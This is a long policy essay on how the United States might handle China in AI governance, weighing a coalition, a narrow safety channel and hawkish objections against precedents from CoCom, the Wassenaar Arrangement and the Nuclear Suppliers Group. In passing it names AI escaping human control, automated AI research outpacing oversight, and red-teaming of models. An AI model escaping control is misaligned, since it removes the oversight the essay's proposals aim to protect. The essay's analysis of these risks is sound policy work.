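Broad negotiations are slow. The UN dialogue's second session will come about 20 months after the resolution that created the dialogue. The UN panel estimates that the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, so over those 20 months the tasks would become 7 to 32 times larger. Ryan responds that negotiations should begin before the next leap in AI capabilities. Scher and colleagues would limit the number of decision-makers and start with confidence-building and transparency measures while political support for a full treaty is lacking.

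A larger group may also settle for weaker rules. In the earlier example, where states chose a level of cooperation between 0 and 10, the keen founders chose 8, and a state that preferred 3 stayed out but would have accepted anything below 6. Suppose that state is China, and everyone else joins. If danger simply rises with computing power, and China has 15% of it, a group at 8 without China provides an average protection of 6.8, which is better than almost 6 with China. If one careless developer anywhere could cause a catastrophe, protection depends on the lowest level, which is 0 without China and almost 6 with it.

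Scher and colleagues hold the second view, which makes sense for a system nobody can control. The first view is more accurate for everyday hacking, where each unsafe model adds some harm, and a strict group without China might do more good there.

Scher and colleagues would give both founding powers a veto. A training run would not start if either country's inspector refused to approve it, so disagreement would lead to the more cautious outcome. But the council would also need consensus to approve challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites, so a government accused of cheating could block the inspection. The treaty's technical director could tighten the limits in an emergency, but only for 30 days unless both powers agreed to keep the change. The main safeguard is that each country would keep using its own satellites and intelligence services, which the other could not veto.

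Inspection would also give rivals a close look at each other's work. Scher and colleagues admit that verification could leak sensitive information and that their agreement would give up the American lead. Companies would have to submit the code and data for every run above 10^22 operations. Inspectors would examine them under supervision and could not take storage devices away, but they could still remember what they read. The draft agreement reduces this risk by allowing only approved techniques in such runs, so the code should contain few new secrets. But if the agreement collapsed, each side would resume the race knowing where the other's declared chips were.

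## The case for a separate safety channel beside the bloc

Amodei's June plan would require China to meet a coalition's conditions first, while the plans for early inclusion would have Washington share the writing of the rules. A third group of writers, most of them American, would keep the chip controls, leave China outside the bloc, and immediately open a narrow safety channel with Beijing. Amodei had moved close to this position by November.

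Mark Beall, the Pentagon's first director of AI strategy and policy, describes a simple version of this arrangement in *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* (Townhall, 2026). Above what he calls a "competition floor", the United States would compete as hard as it could and keep tightening export controls. Below the floor, it would coordinate with China on two dangers that cross borders: the use of AI as a weapon and AI that escapes human control.

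### What would go through the channel

Analysts at RAND, a research organisation that often advises the US government, made a cautious version of this case in *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025). They worried that technical help with safety would also make Chinese models stronger. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, can teach it Communist Party ideology as easily as liberal values. Developers can turn a test of hacking skill into training material. Research on the inner workings of models has in a few cases inspired more efficient designs, which help companies short of chips.

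RAND therefore advised American officials to discuss risk management, thresholds for concern and incident reporting, but to be wary of technical cooperation. The United States might learn more than it taught about incident reporting, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it.

Sheehan (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment, in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, would go further and share methods of testing for dangerous abilities, such as designing new pathogens. Under this approach, which Sheehan calls "AI safety in parallel", each country would adopt safeguards for its own reasons, whatever the other did, and the exchange would help each improve its safeguards. Sheehan argues that a technique that made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary. Sheehan's colleague Singer (2026), in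 *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, argues that the two sides could discuss how to organise red teams, which try to make a model misbehave, but not the prompts that extract sensitive data or the specialist biology that developers feed into models.

The most generous proposal is in the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The centre, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, wants both countries to publish their latest research on alignment (making AI pursue the aims its developers intend) and on controlling models. It thinks American publication might be worthwhile even if China published nothing, because Chinese companies could build the results into the open models that people everywhere download. It also says better alignment techniques give no lasting competitive advantage. That is doubtful, because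 reinforcement learning from human feedback, which grew partly out of safety research, helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use.

None of these exchanges would verify anything. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, tries to fill that gap in a 2026 report. It recommends that Congress and the Commerce Department tighten controls on chips and chip-making machines. It also recommends that American officials use their dialogue with China to write guidelines on automated AI research and to discuss which verification technologies each side would use and whether the two would audit each other or bring in a third party.

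The United States would meanwhile build prototypes through a consortium of industry and the government's AI testing centre. IFP reports that, by an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification of AI. It expects that a reliable agreement using today's tools would need mass inspections or closed data centres, so any attempt to slow AI selectively could turn into a general pause. IFP also proposes that the safety network work with China on guidelines and verification, which would open the bloc slightly to it.

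### The employees' letter

IFP wrote its report in response to a public letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed it by July 29, 2026, the day after it appeared (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and the number later passed 1,300. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They argued that AI may soon speed up its own development beyond human control, that no company or country wants to slow down alone, and that they lack the means to slow down together.

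Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and both companies endorsed it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reprints it and estimates that about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's had signed. The letter therefore shows that many senior insiders are worried, but not that most employees are.

The letter mentions neither China nor export controls, which lets people with very different plans sign it. Dean Ball of OpenAI, one of the signatories, thought the United States and China would be enough to begin with. The Trump administration was not persuaded. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI talks, said on September 8 that the country could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted by the Center for American Progress). At their summit later that month, the two governments agreed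 on a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents, but neither agreed to slow anything, as SCSP (2026) notes in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*

### What the channel depends on

A safety channel has to exclude disputes over chips. The first official AI talks between the Biden administration and China, held in Geneva in May 2024, did not. The Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted the chip export controls lifted. Wider disputes can also halt a channel. China broke off climate talks with the United States in 2022 over House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, according to *MAD problem*, a magazine article on AI diplomacy, though the two countries later resumed them.

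Another test came in November 2026, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after reports of a relationship with an alleged Chinese spy. Huang disputes the spying allegation and was back in the job within two weeks. Congress was considering several bills to tighten the controls, and the Commerce Department was finishing its rule on foreign data centres. A Bloomberg columnist wrote that there was no longer hope for safety talks, but MacCarthy (2026), in *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track*, pointed out that technical discussions were still scheduled. That is mildly encouraging, but Beijing gives up little by meeting. The tracks would come under more strain if Washington announced a new control just after Chinese engineers had disclosed something sensitive.

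The case for the channel also depends on each side gaining when the other's models become safer. Both sides clearly gain from safeguards against an engineered virus or an AI agent loose on the internet. The gain is less clear when a safeguard makes people trust a model more, because they may also use it more. RAND feared that sharing "seatbelts and brakes" would help Chinese organisations drive faster, and American officials once withheld nuclear weapon locks from Pakistan partly out of a similar fear. To use invented numbers, if a shared technique cut the chance of an accident by 25% each time someone used a model, and Chinese organisations then used their models 40% more, the total risk would rise by 5% (0.75 × 1.4 = 1.05). If the technique cut the chance by 90%, use would have to grow tenfold to cancel the gain.

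Finally, advocates expect contacts made now to be useful in a crisis. According to RAND, earlier meetings between experts helped Washington share those locks with Moscow, while a lack of contact made sharing them with China harder. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, counts a dozen informal dialogues between Chinese and Western groups since 2023. Singer reports that the Shanghai AI Lab has run its own tests for extreme risks, and that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark found the results similar to his company's. But by a count Thorbecke cites, only five of ten leading Chinese developers published safety results with any release in the past year. Americans who get to know China's safety researchers might still not know the people who decide what gets released.

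### What the hawks say

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that Beijing wants limits on AI so that it can cheat while American courts hold American companies to the rules, and catch up while the leader slows down. They think inspectors could not catch the cheating, because the same model can draft a legal brief or a phishing campaign with no visible change in inventory. They also expect cooperation to spread know-how, as Atoms for Peace sometimes did. They advise denying China the technology and moving as fast as possible.

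Most of this applies to treaties. A channel for exchanging practices would limit no American company and give Beijing no rule to break. It would give China time only if Washington held back controls to keep the talks going, and in November the Commerce Department pressed ahead with them. Jeannette Chu, a former export-control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing, replies more combatively in Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that officials who keep talking learn what China is doing and where it is vulnerable. Chinese officials can read her argument too, and it gives them a reason to say little.

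The hawks' case gets stronger once the channel moves from exchanging advice to verifying promises. R Street's *AI Dialogue with China* recommends stopping before that point, with talks and a hotline but no binding agreement. Yet the hawks' own programme would make verification easier. Dodge and Hochberg want Washington to police chips far more strictly, including those already sold. IFP proposes a registry of American chip sales for much the same purpose, and notes that it would also help verify an agreement.

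Chris McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, accepts a narrow dialogue but expects little from it. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he argues that China will treat safety talks as a way to get technology as long as it thinks it can catch up. China was about eight months behind in the spring of 2026. If tighter controls widened the gap to 18 or 24 months, he thinks Beijing would want limits on American AI badly enough to accept limits on its own, and would fear being caught breaking them.

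Chinese officials would have trouble telling McGuire's talks apart from those that MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Both proposals keep export controls off the agenda. But MacCarthy and Schonander want only an exchange of technical practice, with no bargaining, and insist that the United States must not use safety talks to hold back Chinese models.

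### What China might ask for

Advocates of inclusion have the opposite worry, that a country under embargo will refuse to cooperate until the embargo ends. There is good evidence for this besides Geneva. When Beall met Communist Party advisers and heads of AI laboratories in China in 2026, they raised export controls, limits on renting chips abroad and trade blacklists before they asked to talk about managing risk. Before the September talks, an account affiliated with China's state broadcaster set two conditions. Washington had to separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and show that any rules would bind its own companies. The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib doubt that China would accept any deal that kept it permanently in second place. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), they would use the threat of throttling to get a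 mutual deal, which makes restrictions part of the negotiation again.

Sheehan and Singer would refuse to trade chips for safety cooperation. Sheehan argues that safety work takes sustained effort, and that a government doing it only as a concession would do it badly. If the Chinese side wanted only chips, he would walk away. The Center for American Progress thinks Beijing has a reason to cooperate even without chips, because a runaway American model that caused chaos in China could threaten the party's hold on power.

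These replies are convincing for an exchange of testing methods, which requires little of China and may teach it something, but they are much weaker for inspections. A government that let foreigners count its chips would give up secrets, and the only return anyone in this camp has proposed is the right to inspect American data centres, which American companies would resist. Sheehan admits that safety in parallel may not be enough.

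### Where the three positions part

All three camps want China's conduct checked eventually. They disagree about what would bring that about, and on six points the evidence can help.

1. Can a bloc admit its own target? Amodei's June plan needs this to be possible without the bloc losing its purpose. Russia's entry into CoCom's successor is the obvious case, provided that one asks how much Russia had changed beforehand.

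2. How much does a shared danger change? McGuire notes that Washington and Moscow signed their first nuclear agreements only after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and that China's leaders have been through nothing like it. The Center for American Progress hopes that the Hugging Face break-in was frightening enough to start a conversation. The nuclear and missile supplier groups show what earlier scares did.

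3. Do rules spread to a state that had no hand in writing them? If they do, the safety network can settle its methods now and China can adopt them later. If not, Ryan is right about legitimacy. Governments have argued over rules for state hacking long enough to provide some evidence.

4. Can checks survive an embargo? The separate channel depends on this more than the other plans do, because it would leave the controls in place for good. American nuclear scientists worked with Soviet and Chinese laboratories while their government restricted exports to both countries.

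5. Can anyone check AI without giving the technology away? Dodge and Hochberg call verification against an adversary almost impossible, while IFP thinks that a funded research programme could make it practical. This is mostly a question for engineers, and history can help only a little.

6. What would China accept in exchange for inspectors? McGuire says that Chinese companies and officials call the chip controls their biggest constraint, which would make relief valuable. MacCarthy says Beijing no longer wants to depend on American chips and would rather put up with worse ones from Huawei. If MacCarthy is right, the coalition's main inducement is already losing its value, and so is the concession that Sheehan and Singer refuse to make.

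## Whether a bloc can admit its target: CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The obvious precedent for shutting a rival out and later letting it in is Russia's seat in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that coordinates export controls on weapons and dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses). It replaced CoCom, whose members had spent four decades keeping such goods from the Soviet Union. In outline, this history fits Amodei's June plan, since a coalition held firm and the rival changed and then got a seat, but the details fit less well.

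### How CoCom worked

The United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949. By the end, its 17 members were Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. *The Reincarnation of CoCom* (Lipson 1999) describes weekly consultations in a basement room in an annex of the American embassy in Paris.

CoCom's members kept three lists, covering munitions, atomic energy and dual-use industrial goods. They had to agree unanimously to add or remove an item, and most of their quarrels were over the industrial list. Each government then wrote its own version of the lists into national law.

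If a French company wanted to sell Hungary a computer on CoCom's industrial list, French officials had to ask the committee for an exception, which any other member could refuse. The United States was the most likely to do so, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Military Technology and Conventional Weapons Export Controls* (2006), a briefing for the US Congress. CoCom was not based on a treaty, so international law would not have stopped France from making the sale anyway.

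Scholars disagree about why the allies usually complied. An older account credits American threats to cut off Marshall Plan aid. Lipson prefers Michael Mastanduno's explanation, which most scholars accept. He argues that the Europeans knew Washington wanted their economies rebuilt more than it wanted a tight embargo, so the threats were not credible, and that the Korean War persuaded them to join in. If Mastanduno is right, fear of the rival held the bloc together better than American pressure did, which is a bad sign for the MATCH Act's attempt to impose chip controls on the Dutch.

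### Different terms for Moscow and Beijing

CoCom's treatment of China is a closer precedent for the chip controls than its treatment of the Soviet Union, because China's government never fell. CoCom still changed its terms for China several times.

After Chinese troops entered the Korean War in late 1950, the UN General Assembly recommended an embargo on arms and strategic materials. In 1952 the allies created a separate China Committee, which barred members from selling China roughly 200 items that they could sell to the Soviet Union. This "China differential" lasted until four years after the war. British officials complained that it was pointless, since Moscow could buy the goods and pass them on, and British firms wanted the business. In 1957 Britain announced it would apply the same list to both countries, and most other members followed. The United States kept a near-total ban on trade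 with China until 1971.

By 1980 the order of preference had reversed, and China was getting better terms from CoCom than the Soviet Union. Washington wanted China as a counterweight to Moscow, and Deng Xiaoping had begun to open the Chinese economy. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States persuaded the other members to stop granting general exceptions for sales to the Soviet Union. In 1985 the members further eased controls on China by letting each government license sales in more than two dozen categories of goods on its own authority, needing only to notify the others. China was still a target of the controls and had no seat on the committee.

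After the Chinese army killed protesters in Beijing in June 1989, the United States and its allies dropped plans to loosen export controls on China further. A year later they relaxed controls on Eastern Europe, where Communist governments were losing power, and China lost much of its advantage over those countries.

A war, British trade, a common enemy and a massacre explain these changes better than how China used the technology it bought. That record is awkward for anyone trying to persuade a Chinese official to accept inspections in return for chips. CoCom's members improved China's terms when they needed it against Moscow, and they stopped because of the massacre, which no inspector's report could have changed.

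### How CoCom ended

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. In November 1992 CoCom's members met their former targets in Paris at the new CoCom Cooperation Forum, which was meant to relax restrictions step by step. Forty-two countries took part, according to *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit.

The members closed CoCom, though they could have built on this and enlarged it. NATO faced the same problem but continued, and later admitted several of its old adversaries. The American delegation to Wassenaar traced the decision to close CoCom to talks between Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin in Vancouver in April 1993, while one journalist wrote that Germany had demanded the closure.

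Lipson finds several motives for ending CoCom. Exporters in member countries worried about losing business, and many allies thought the United States dominated the committee. American officials had also concluded that the embargo was slowing Russia's move to a market economy and the conversion of its arms factories to civilian work. Russia did not want to join CoCom either. The Russian news agency ITAR-TASS reported in March 1994 that Moscow wanted a completely new body rather than a reformed one.

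CoCom's 17 members agreed at a meeting in The Hague on November 16, 1993, to close it and build a successor. They called the successor the New Forum until they named it after Wassenaar, the Dutch town where they negotiated it. CoCom ended on March 31, 1994, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's own history. The members had hoped to have the replacement ready by then, but it took more than two years longer. In the meantime each government applied the old lists as it saw fit, and some people called this interval "NoCom".

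CoCom's members wanted a successor largely because of Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, Western governments discovered how advanced Iraq's weapons programmes were, and American officials blamed indiscriminate exports. The new group would therefore try to keep dangerous goods from a few states that worried its members, and for that Russia was more useful as a member than as an outsider.

### Russia's promise on Iran

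Russia said in January 1994 that it wanted to join. That spring American officials said they would oppose its entry as long as it sold weapons to Iran. Russia had contracts to supply Iran with Kilo-class submarines, T-72 tanks and fighter aircraft, and its decision to sell Iran nuclear power reactors worsened the dispute.

At a meeting in December 1994, the United States reportedly pressed the others to start the group without Russia. The Europeans refused because they thought a group without such a large arms exporter would be neither effective nor legitimate. They and the Japanese were ready to admit Russia first and settle the Iran question later. Ryan and Amodei have much the same disagreement over AI.

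Vice President Al Gore and Prime Minister Viktor Chernomyrdin settled the matter in June 1995. Russia promised not to sign new arms contracts with Iran or sell it equipment for reprocessing nuclear fuel. In a confidential document, Russia also agreed to complete its existing contracts by the end of 1999, and the United States agreed not to penalise it for those deliveries. The Americans dropped their objection, and in September the group welcomed Russia along with the Czech Republic, Hungary, Poland and Slovakia. Negotiations were due to finish by the end of that year, so Russia had only a few months to influence the rules.

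The promise lasted about five years. Russia missed the 1999 deadline to finish its deliveries. In October 2000, in the middle of Gore's presidential campaign, *The New York Times* revealed the confidential terms. The next month Russia told the United States it would no longer be bound by them from December 1. In late 2005 Russia agreed to sell Iran about $700 million worth of Tor-M1 air-defence missiles.

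Russia kept its seat throughout. The other members could not have removed it, because Wassenaar has no procedure for expelling anyone, as CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* explains, and creating one would need Russia's vote. They had given Russia a permanent seat in exchange for a promise that Moscow could withdraw at a few weeks' notice. The earlier hypothetical trade of chips for inspections depended on whether the rival could trust the coalition to deliver, but in 1995 the coalition delivered at once and had no leverage over Russia afterwards.

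### What the members gave up

Even with Russia included, the first full meeting, in April 1996, broke down over "undercutting", which means selling something that another member has refused to sell. Russia wanted to report such sales only after completing them, while the others wanted to know as soon as a government issued the licence. The Americans would not agree to set up a secretariat until Russia gave way. "We were not able to accept a sham of an organization," one delegate said. Russia accepted the majority's text in July, and the group started work with 33 members.

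| | CoCom (1949–1994) | Wassenaar (since 1996) |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 17 at the end | 33 at the start, 42 now |
| Target | Communist states, including the Soviet Union and China | No state by name |
| Exporting a listed item | Any member can block another's sale | Each member decides for itself |
| Changing the lists | Every member must agree | Every member must agree |
| Inspectors | None | None |

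The important change is in the third row. The Arms Control Association, an American nonprofit, notes that Wassenaar members cannot veto one another's exports, as CoCom members could. If Germany refuses to sell a sensitive machine tool to a buyer, a Russian company can take the order. The Russian government is supposed to tell the other members within 60 days of approving the licence, so the machine may arrive before they learn of the sale.

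The reporting system was also open to abuse. According to one account that Lipson cites, Russia's entry nearly ended the group because Moscow insisted on using other countries' notices of refused sales as leads for its own sales. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, finds that Russia has tended to treat information exchanges as a way to gather intelligence. The AI safety network would face a similar risk if its members began exchanging details of successful attacks on one another's models.

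Most members wanted a weaker group than CoCom, whether or not Russia joined. The Congressional Research Service found that no participant favoured the strong controls and American dominance of the CoCom years. France and Germany resisted naming Iran and Iraq as targets, and both joined Russia in opposing an American proposal for advance notice of arms sales to troubled regions. Russia's membership mattered more later, when the United States tried to tighten the rules. In December 1999 American delegates proposed a ban on undercutting, and the Russian and Ukrainian delegates reportedly blocked it.

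Downs and his colleagues would have advised starting small, because their model showed how a few keen founders can hold later members to a high standard. Lipson considered that advice but thought it was too late to apply, partly because excluding a major supplier would have opened a serious gap in the controls.

That argument applies only partly to AI. China sells few advanced chips abroad, so the chip controls do not depend on its cooperation the way an arms embargo on Iran depended on Russia's. But anyone can download the best Chinese open models, so a safety standard that covers only American and allied developers has the kind of gap the Europeans feared in 1994.

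### China stays outside

In April 1994, the chair of the negotiations reportedly had a mandate to open talks with China about joining at a later stage. Japan hoped China might even be a founding member, but the United States never expected it. American officials said members had not invited China because of its weapons exports to Iran and Pakistan, among other failings.

The United States had made the same complaint about Russia and had accepted a promise. But the Europeans had insisted on including Russia, and no group of members insisted on including China. Western governments also wanted Yeltsin to succeed. Yeltsin had told Clinton in Vancouver that their countries could work together on proliferation because they were "now democratic partners", a description Washington would not have applied to China in 1994.

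China applied to join Wassenaar in the 2000s, around the time it joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) recounted in June 2026 that members still worried about China's proliferation record, the application stalled, and China lost interest. SIPRI's analysts proposed that members reconsider the application, though they called this highly challenging in the current climate.

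China has copied some of the group's rules without joining it. A separate SIPRI study in April 2026 found that reforms since 2020 have brought Chinese control lists closer to those of Wassenaar and the other supplier groups. This resembles adherence, but Beijing has not described it that way, and in UN resolutions China has complained that multilateral controls impose "undue restrictions" on developing countries. China has also copied less welcome practices. Since 2023 Chinese officials have restricted exports of critical minerals to pressure the United States and Japan, and they now claim authority over foreign companies that re-export Chinese goods, a practice China used to criticise Washington for.

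### Russia's veto after 2022

List changes still require every member's consent, so Russia has one of the powers CoCom's members had, a veto over those changes. It had occasionally obstructed updates before, but began to do so regularly after invading Ukraine in February 2022. The European Commission (2025) blamed "the behaviour of Russia" for how few changes members had been able to agree on.

Russia has not blocked every change to the control list. At the end of 2022 the members, including Russia, adopted new controls on technology for supersonic flight and submarine propulsion. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) records updated entries for lasers, imaging sensors, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and paragliders, but none for quantum computers or advanced chips. CSIS adds that a new technology can take up to three years to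 reach the list, so some of the delay would have happened without Russia.

Other members responded by adopting the blocked controls themselves. In 2024 France, Britain, Canada, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Japan and Norway, among others, introduced or tightened national controls, many of them on quantum computing and semiconductors. That September the Commerce Department began letting exporters ship certain technologies without a licence to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. Eleven countries qualified, though not all of them for every one of the 24 technologies listed. These arrangements amount to a smaller bloc of Wassenaar members that excludes Russia.

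The European Union's common list was legally supposed to reflect what the supplier groups had agreed, and Russia was blocking agreement. In May 2025 all 27 member states told the Commission that they had accepted further commitments, in the words of the European Commission's *EU list of dual use items* (2025), "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". This allowed the Commission to add items on which the whole group had never agreed.

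It did so again in 2026. The new entries include some advanced computing chips and equipment for inspecting the masks used in the most advanced chipmaking, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). Wassenaar's published summary of its 2025 decisions does not mention such items, so they probably came from the extra commitments. The updated list took effect on November 20, according to AEB's exporter guide *Check your material master* (2026). Goods central to the AI chip controls thus seem to have reached the European list by a route governments created to get around Russia.

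The workaround has drawbacks. *EU updates dual-use control list*, a note by the law firm Hogan Lovells, points out that national lists differ in wording and coverage. Small companies struggle to follow them. But the members still use Wassenaar meetings to discuss the technical details. SIPRI's analysts credit the group with hosting talks on quantum computers, chips and 3D printing that fed into the later national controls. The members have not tried to close the group down, and its next annual meeting is due in Vienna this month.

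The rival's veto did limited damage here because export controls are national laws, which willing governments can pass without the rival's consent. A veto would do far more harm in a body whose members must act together, such as the council that would approve inspections under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

### Did CoCom admit its target?

CoCom never admitted the Soviet Union or Russia. The Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, CoCom closed in 1994, and Russia joined a different organisation, the Wassenaar Arrangement, in 1995. The Arrangement's founding document states that it is not directed against any state or group of states, and its members had given up the right to block one another's sales.

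CoCom targeted China and the Soviet Union over the same decades, so China is a rough comparison for Russia. China's government stayed in power, and the country is still not a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement. That fits the idea that a rival has to change its government before its former opponents will admit it. But two cases can't establish this, because Russia also had European sponsors and a much larger arms industry.

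Russia's entry into the Wassenaar Arrangement gives supporters of a democratic coalition some evidence that a bloc's founders can admit a former enemy. Russia's old opponents admitted it less than four years after the Soviet collapse, in return for a promise to sign no new arms contracts with Iran, and let it complete the old ones. But Amodei's June plan would require the founders to admit the present Chinese government. The nearest precedent is from 1985, when CoCom eased its terms for Communist China. CoCom offered China goods but no share in decisions, and it acted because both sides feared Moscow.

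A bolder version of the argument is that the embargo helped to bring down the Soviet government and so led to Russia's admission to Wassenaar. Denying the Soviet Union technology for 42 years presumably did its economy some harm. But the collapse had many other causes, and the Chinese Communist Party stayed in power under CoCom's embargo, including several years of stricter controls than the Soviet Union faced. Nobody can tell from CoCom's history alone how much the embargo contributed.

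Ryan's side can point out that the Europeans won the argument about legitimacy and that the group they insisted on has lasted 30 years. It also includes a member, Russia, that blocks its most important updates. Lipson hoped in 1999 that officials from former target states would absorb the habits of export control by working alongside Western colleagues, and suggested that members might admit states with poor records for that reason. But Russia's conduct has depended much more on politics in Moscow than on membership. It cooperated while Yeltsin's government wanted to belong to the West and obstructed once Putin's government was at war with Ukraine, which is also a member. A supporter of inclusion could fairly reply that Russia would have done no better outside the group, though without a seat it would have had no veto.

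CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement provide little evidence about a separate safety channel, because neither organisation tried to open one. Washington and Moscow negotiated their nuclear arms agreements outside CoCom while it continued to meet in Paris.

### Paperwork in place of inspection

Neither body did the kind of verification an AI agreement would require. CoCom had import certificates and delivery verification, in which the importing country's government confirmed on paper that the goods had arrived. This helped members catch diversion through friendly countries, but it gave nobody the right to check what a member or a target country was doing.

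The weakness of relying on declarations showed in the early 1980s, when Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union milling machines that could shape quieter submarine propellers. The company had told Japanese officials that the machines were simpler models. CoCom learned of the sale only when an employee of a trading firm involved in the deal wrote to its Paris office.

Wassenaar relies on declarations even more. Prospective members must show adequate export controls and responsible policies towards a few states of concern, but the Congressional Research Service found that these criteria rest essentially on members' own statements. Reporting is voluntary. In the first exchange of information, in September 1996, only half the members sent data on dual-use exports, although participation improved the following year. Russia has been a member for three decades, and in that time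 no other member has gained the right to inspect a Russian factory.

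## Whether a shared danger makes room for rivals: nuclear and missile supplier groups

While CoCom was keeping computers and machine tools from the Soviet Union, six of its members met Soviet officials in London to make it harder for other countries to build nuclear weapons. The seven countries founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), whose members agree on common conditions for selling nuclear goods. Both groups restricted exports and had many of the same Western members, but the NSG's rules applied to sales to third countries.

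### Moscow at the first meeting

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device. Canada had sold it the reactor that helped make the plutonium, and the United States had supplied heavy water, which some reactors need to run. That August Secretary of State Henry Kissinger decided to bring the main exporters together, beginning with the Soviet Union and France. His advisers assumed the Soviet Union would take part, according to the American records in the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). They wondered only how it would feel about being the one Communist participant, and considered assuring it that its allies could join later. By December the Soviet Union had agreed to attend.

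France took about four months longer. It had refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and its diplomats feared that other countries would see the group as a cartel. Kissinger won France over by promising that the group would decide by consensus, meet in confidence and leave existing contracts alone. The consensus rule, which China has since used to keep India out, was a concession to an American ally. The exemption for existing contracts also set a precedent, as Russia and China later defended disputed reactor sales by pointing to earlier agreements.

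The founders of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed on their guidelines in November 1975, and the next year they admitted seven more countries, three of them Soviet allies. The Soviet public heard little about the group. NonPro Archive's *Page 11 from FCO 66844 Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy 1976* (2023) describes a note in which British diplomats in Moscow remarked on the first explicit mention of the group in the Soviet press, a 1976 report by the TASS news agency.

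Moscow had its own reasons to take part. It began giving China nuclear technology in 1955, but grew alarmed at Mao Zedong's plans for a bomb and ended the cooperation in 1961. China tested a bomb in 1964. *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (*Strategic Trade Review*, 2017) argues that this experience made Soviet officials receptive when Canada and the United States complained that India had misused their exports.

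The same article finds that the superpowers kept their other disputes out of the group throughout the Cold War. But the group did not meet between 1978 and 1991, which makes this less impressive. A dispute among Western allies caused the break. President Carter's officials wanted exporters to sell only to countries that opened all their nuclear sites to inspectors, and France and West Germany refused.

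But American and Soviet officials kept working together in those years, while CoCom's embargo continued. They shared intelligence on South Africa's nuclear weapons programme. Both governments also pursued reports that a West German exporter was sending Soviet heavy water to India and Pakistan on false papers. Moscow then cracked down on officials in Ukraine who were shipping heavy water abroad in batches just under the 1,000-kilogram threshold for controls.

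A shared danger did make room for a rival here, but the danger came from third countries, and neither superpower had to open its own facilities to inspection. Washington and Beijing might similarly agree that neither country's companies would publish an AI model that could help terrorists make a pathogen, since each could want that for its own security. The Hugging Face break-in is a poor parallel to India's nuclear test because it began inside an American company. A Chinese official could reasonably ask to inspect that company, and the NSG's founders never had to accept such an inspection.

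### The agency, the treaty and then the suppliers

The NSG was a late addition to a system that already included both superpowers. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was founded in 1957 with the United States and the Soviet Union as members, five years before the Cuban Missile Crisis, which McGuire treats as the shock that made American–Soviet nuclear agreements possible. Belfield notes that the agency's safeguards, the accounting checks and inspections that confirm nuclear material has not gone into weapons, at first covered only research reactors and small power reactors.

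The NPT opened for signature in London, Moscow and Washington in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Its export rules covered nuclear materials and equipment but not know-how, and France had not joined. The suppliers then filled both gaps. A separate group for missiles, the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), followed in 1987.

| Body | Began | Moscow joined | Beijing joined | Inspections of members |
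|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | 1957 | At the start | 1984 | Yes, but only by consent in weapon states |
| NPT | 1970 | At the start | 1992 | By the IAEA |
| NSG | 1975 | At the start | 2004 | None of its own |
| MTCR | 1987 | 1995 | Applied in 2004, no seat | None |

Belfield's proposal to sell advanced chips only to countries that pass inspection copies a rule that nuclear suppliers were slow to adopt. In 1992, 35 years after the IAEA was founded, the NSG's members agreed to refuse reactors and fuel to any state without recognised nuclear weapons unless it let the agency inspect all its nuclear activities. They had to wait for France to join the NPT, which it did that year. Belfield accepts that building AI versions of these arrangements might take decades.

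AI governance has also gone in the opposite order. The chip controls began in 2022, and no treaty or inspection agency supports them. A country that the nuclear suppliers turned away at least knew it had to accept full inspections to qualify. Washington has not told Beijing what safety commitments would make China eligible for the best chips. The order may not be decisive, though, since China joined the nuclear institutions decades after other states had written their rules.

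### Inspection by invitation

Rivals belonged to the IAEA and the NPT, which Ryan takes as a model for AI, but the IAEA inspectors' job was not to check the superpowers.

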